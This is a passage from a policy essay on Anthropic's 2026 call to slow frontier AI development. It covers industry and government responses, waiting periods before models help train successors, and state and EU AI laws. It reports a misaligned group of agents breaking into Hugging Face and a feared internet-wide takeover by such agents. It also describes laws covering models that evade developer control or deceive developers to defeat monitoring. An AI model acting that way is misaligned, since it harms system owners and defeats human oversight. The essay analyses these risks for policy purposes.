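The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* agreed with the warning but said Anthropic had understated how hard the technology would be to control. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had filed to go public only days earlier. The filing came just after a funding round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

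The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for mandatory tests of advanced models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted the tests to cover loss of control and automated AI research as well as hacking and biological weapons.

### Amodei's three steps

By September, Amodei was asking the industry to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

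He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify them.

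Only the first step was binding, and only on Anthropic. It is meant to let outsiders confirm that a company is keeping whatever limits it later accepts, and does not itself slow anything down.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have used the extra time well. The models of that period could not act as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He believes this objection, that early safety work does not carry over to later systems, no longer applies. He expects that developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two to study today's models.

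### Who agreed and who refused

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours and said his company would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk of xAI also agreed, but doubted that research would slow and suggested that companies could keep new abilities from the public instead. Musk's alternative would do little about self-improvement, because a model that a company keeps to itself can still help build the next one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

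Mark Zuckerberg of Meta refused. He argued that every AI company already has good reason to be careful, because customers will abandon models they cannot trust and courts will hold companies liable for harm. MyJoyOnline's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* reports that he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse agent to improve its security, without asking anyone else to do the same. His argument is reasonable for products but weaker for a model used only inside a company, because customers who never see the model cannot punish the company for its faults.

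Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei's essay, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. In China, the Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto.

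On 29 September, Zuckerberg and Huang signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", along with Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The signers agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, a team that tests them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that nobody can enforce the accord in court. None of these checks limits the pace of development, which probably made the accord easier for opponents of a slowdown to sign.

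### What had changed by November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) reported that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. The company had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not good enough by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

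During the delay, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were due to follow. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for part of the lost time. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

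Amodei still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He instead asked Congress for a law with five parts, which UA.News sets out:

- Companies would assess the risks of a model before training it and before using it in-house, as well as before selling it.
- Government bodies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could block the release of a dangerous one.
- Every leading company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
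- A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to improve later ones.
- No company could train or use a model beyond a given level of ability without suitable safeguards. A government agency would set the levels.

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal later that day. The proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. The main test at the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the model.

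OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better predictions lower the figure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. According to UA.News, the proposal does not specify what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

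### How much a waiting period would slow

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt.

At today's pace, making a company wait before it uses a new model for research would have little effect. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 60 days, and each one makes research 20% faster than the last. If the company has to work with the older model for the first 14 days, the next model arrives 2.3 days late. A 60-day wait would delay it by 10 days.

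The wait has a greater effect when models improve more. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the 14-day wait would delay research by 7 days and the 60-day wait by 30. In a runaway, the waiting period would also set a minimum generation time, which by Ord's result would keep ability from becoming infinite. The table shows the most extreme case, in which training takes no time, each model has to be built by the previous one, and each generation is twice as efficient as the last.

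| Waiting period | Generations in a year | Largest possible gain in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | about 67 million times |
| 60 days | 6 | 64 times |
| 90 days | 4 | 16 times |

Amodei compares the waiting period to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. On these figures, the 60 to 90 days he wants Congress to require would be long enough to have that effect, but the 14 days Anthropic has adopted would not. He has said Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

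### Objections to a slowdown

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants a slowdown because it is ahead. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused the company of "regulatory capture", in which a leading firm shapes the rules to keep out competitors. A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October 2026 and gave critics more to cite. UA.News also reports a reply from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public.

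The timing also supports the critics' case, because Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before the second essay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released its newest commercial models on schedule before the listing, and that the shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced the delay. The rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the slowdown, because index funds had to buy the shares that day. A company can profit from a rule that makes everyone safer, so the rule's effects matter more than the motive behind it. If Anthropic's models are the best at AI research, the 60-to-90-day wait would restrict Anthropic at least as much as its rivals.

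Another objection is that rivals will not follow. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that rivals can match the leading models within months. If only American companies slowed down, they could lose their lead well before that time was up. Amodei proposes slowing China too, through measures such as restricting its access to advanced chips and preventing the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has criticised Anthropic on other points, thinks the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. The case for a long slowdown therefore depends on whether chip controls work.

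American companies may not be free to agree on a pace, because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Amodei asked for permission to coordinate, but Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, responded that people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions, MyJoyOnline reports.

Compliance is also hard to check. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic decides what counts as exempt safety research during the 14 days. The delay is probably real, since the company already disclosed it in its October prospectus. The exemption is harder to check, because a better way to make a model follow instructions may make it both safer and more useful.

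Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem, but Mowshowitz reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets.

Slower progress also delays AI's benefits, which matters personally to Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so by his own estimate, many people could die because of a delay of a year or two. He replies that progress would still seem fast. This is fair if a slowdown only takes a company from twice its old pace back to the old one, and a six-week delay to one training run does far less harm than a long pause. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he is confident that careful developers can make the risks very small, or how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong.

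### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that AI companies should not regulate themselves. He thinks each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic and that the company would revise any that got in its way.

Karpf concentrates on the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the government supervisors who work inside banks. But the law requires banks to accept those supervisors, who can impose large fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that power to become dependent on the company. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of the pay, would sooner or later apply for one. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm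 that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

METR's record only partly supports this. In November it published a less reassuring account of Anthropic's pace than the company's own, despite Anthropic's redactions. ETV Bharat reported that this investigation was separate from the new evaluators' work. Anthropic could have refused the investigation. Good evaluators can therefore tell the public something useful without the power to make a company slow down.

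Amodei had moved closer to Karpf's view by November, when he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line Mowshowitz quotes. Amodei and Karpf still differ over how much the industry should shape the rules. Karpf also wants the government to use its existing powers more, such as the Federal Trade Commission's power to hold companies responsible for harm their products cause.

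### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Lawfare explains that such conditions are meant to spare smaller companies, though startups dispute that this works.

Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", so the law covers loss of control, though it does not mention automated AI research.

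SB 53 covers models that a developer never releases. The developer's framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

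California's SB 53 requires disclosure but does not let the state stop development. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework, but the company decides how strict that framework is. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one document for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. A company can therefore promise less in the document the state enforces than in the one it shows the public.

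New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version follows SB 53 closely, including on loss of control and internal use, and likewise does not single out automated research. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but not their use in-house. Later amendments removed the ban.

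Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and requires similar disclosures from large developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028. An auditor can find that a company has broken its promises, which can't be learned from a published framework alone, but yearly audits are infrequent for a company that releases a new model every two months.

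The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever the developer's revenue. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Act's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, goes further on self-improvement than the state laws do. It makes loss of control one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and lists the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources of risk.

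Companies that sign the code also promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is the closest any of the four laws comes to requiring a company to stop, though the company makes the judgement. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU, order its withdrawal, or fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. But the Act exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market. A model that a company uses only for its own research may therefore fall outside the Act, unless regulators decide it is essential to the products the company sells.

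### A company that doubles its research pace

Suppose a Californian company with $2 billion in annual revenue finishes a new model on 1 February 2027, after training it with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The company keeps the model in-house, and with its help the research goes twice as fast. Nothing has gone wrong. These duties would apply:

| Law | What the company has to do | Can the authorities stop the research? |
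|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Follow its framework on internal use, and send the state a summary of any risk assessment | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Follow its framework | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Meet similar disclosure duties, with an outside audit from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | Probably nothing while the model stays in-house | No |

All these duties would be the same even if the model had not sped up research. On the usual schedule, California might not receive a summary until the end of April. By then the company would have made as much progress as it used to make in six months. The summary would have to mention the doubling only if the company thought it affected the risk of a catastrophe.

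Under Amodei's proposed law, the company would have had to assess the model's risks before training it. It could not have used the model to improve later ones until 2 April at the earliest, or 2 May with a 90-day wait.

A startup with the same model and $400 million in revenue would have fewer duties. In California, it would still have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not need a framework or have to send summaries about internal use to the state.

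Self-improvement can also take a model below the computing threshold. If better software halves the computing needed for a given ability every eight months, a company could match a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations using only 0.75 × 10²⁶ after 16 months, or after eight months at double the pace. The new model would be just as good at AI research, but it would not count as a frontier model under California's law.
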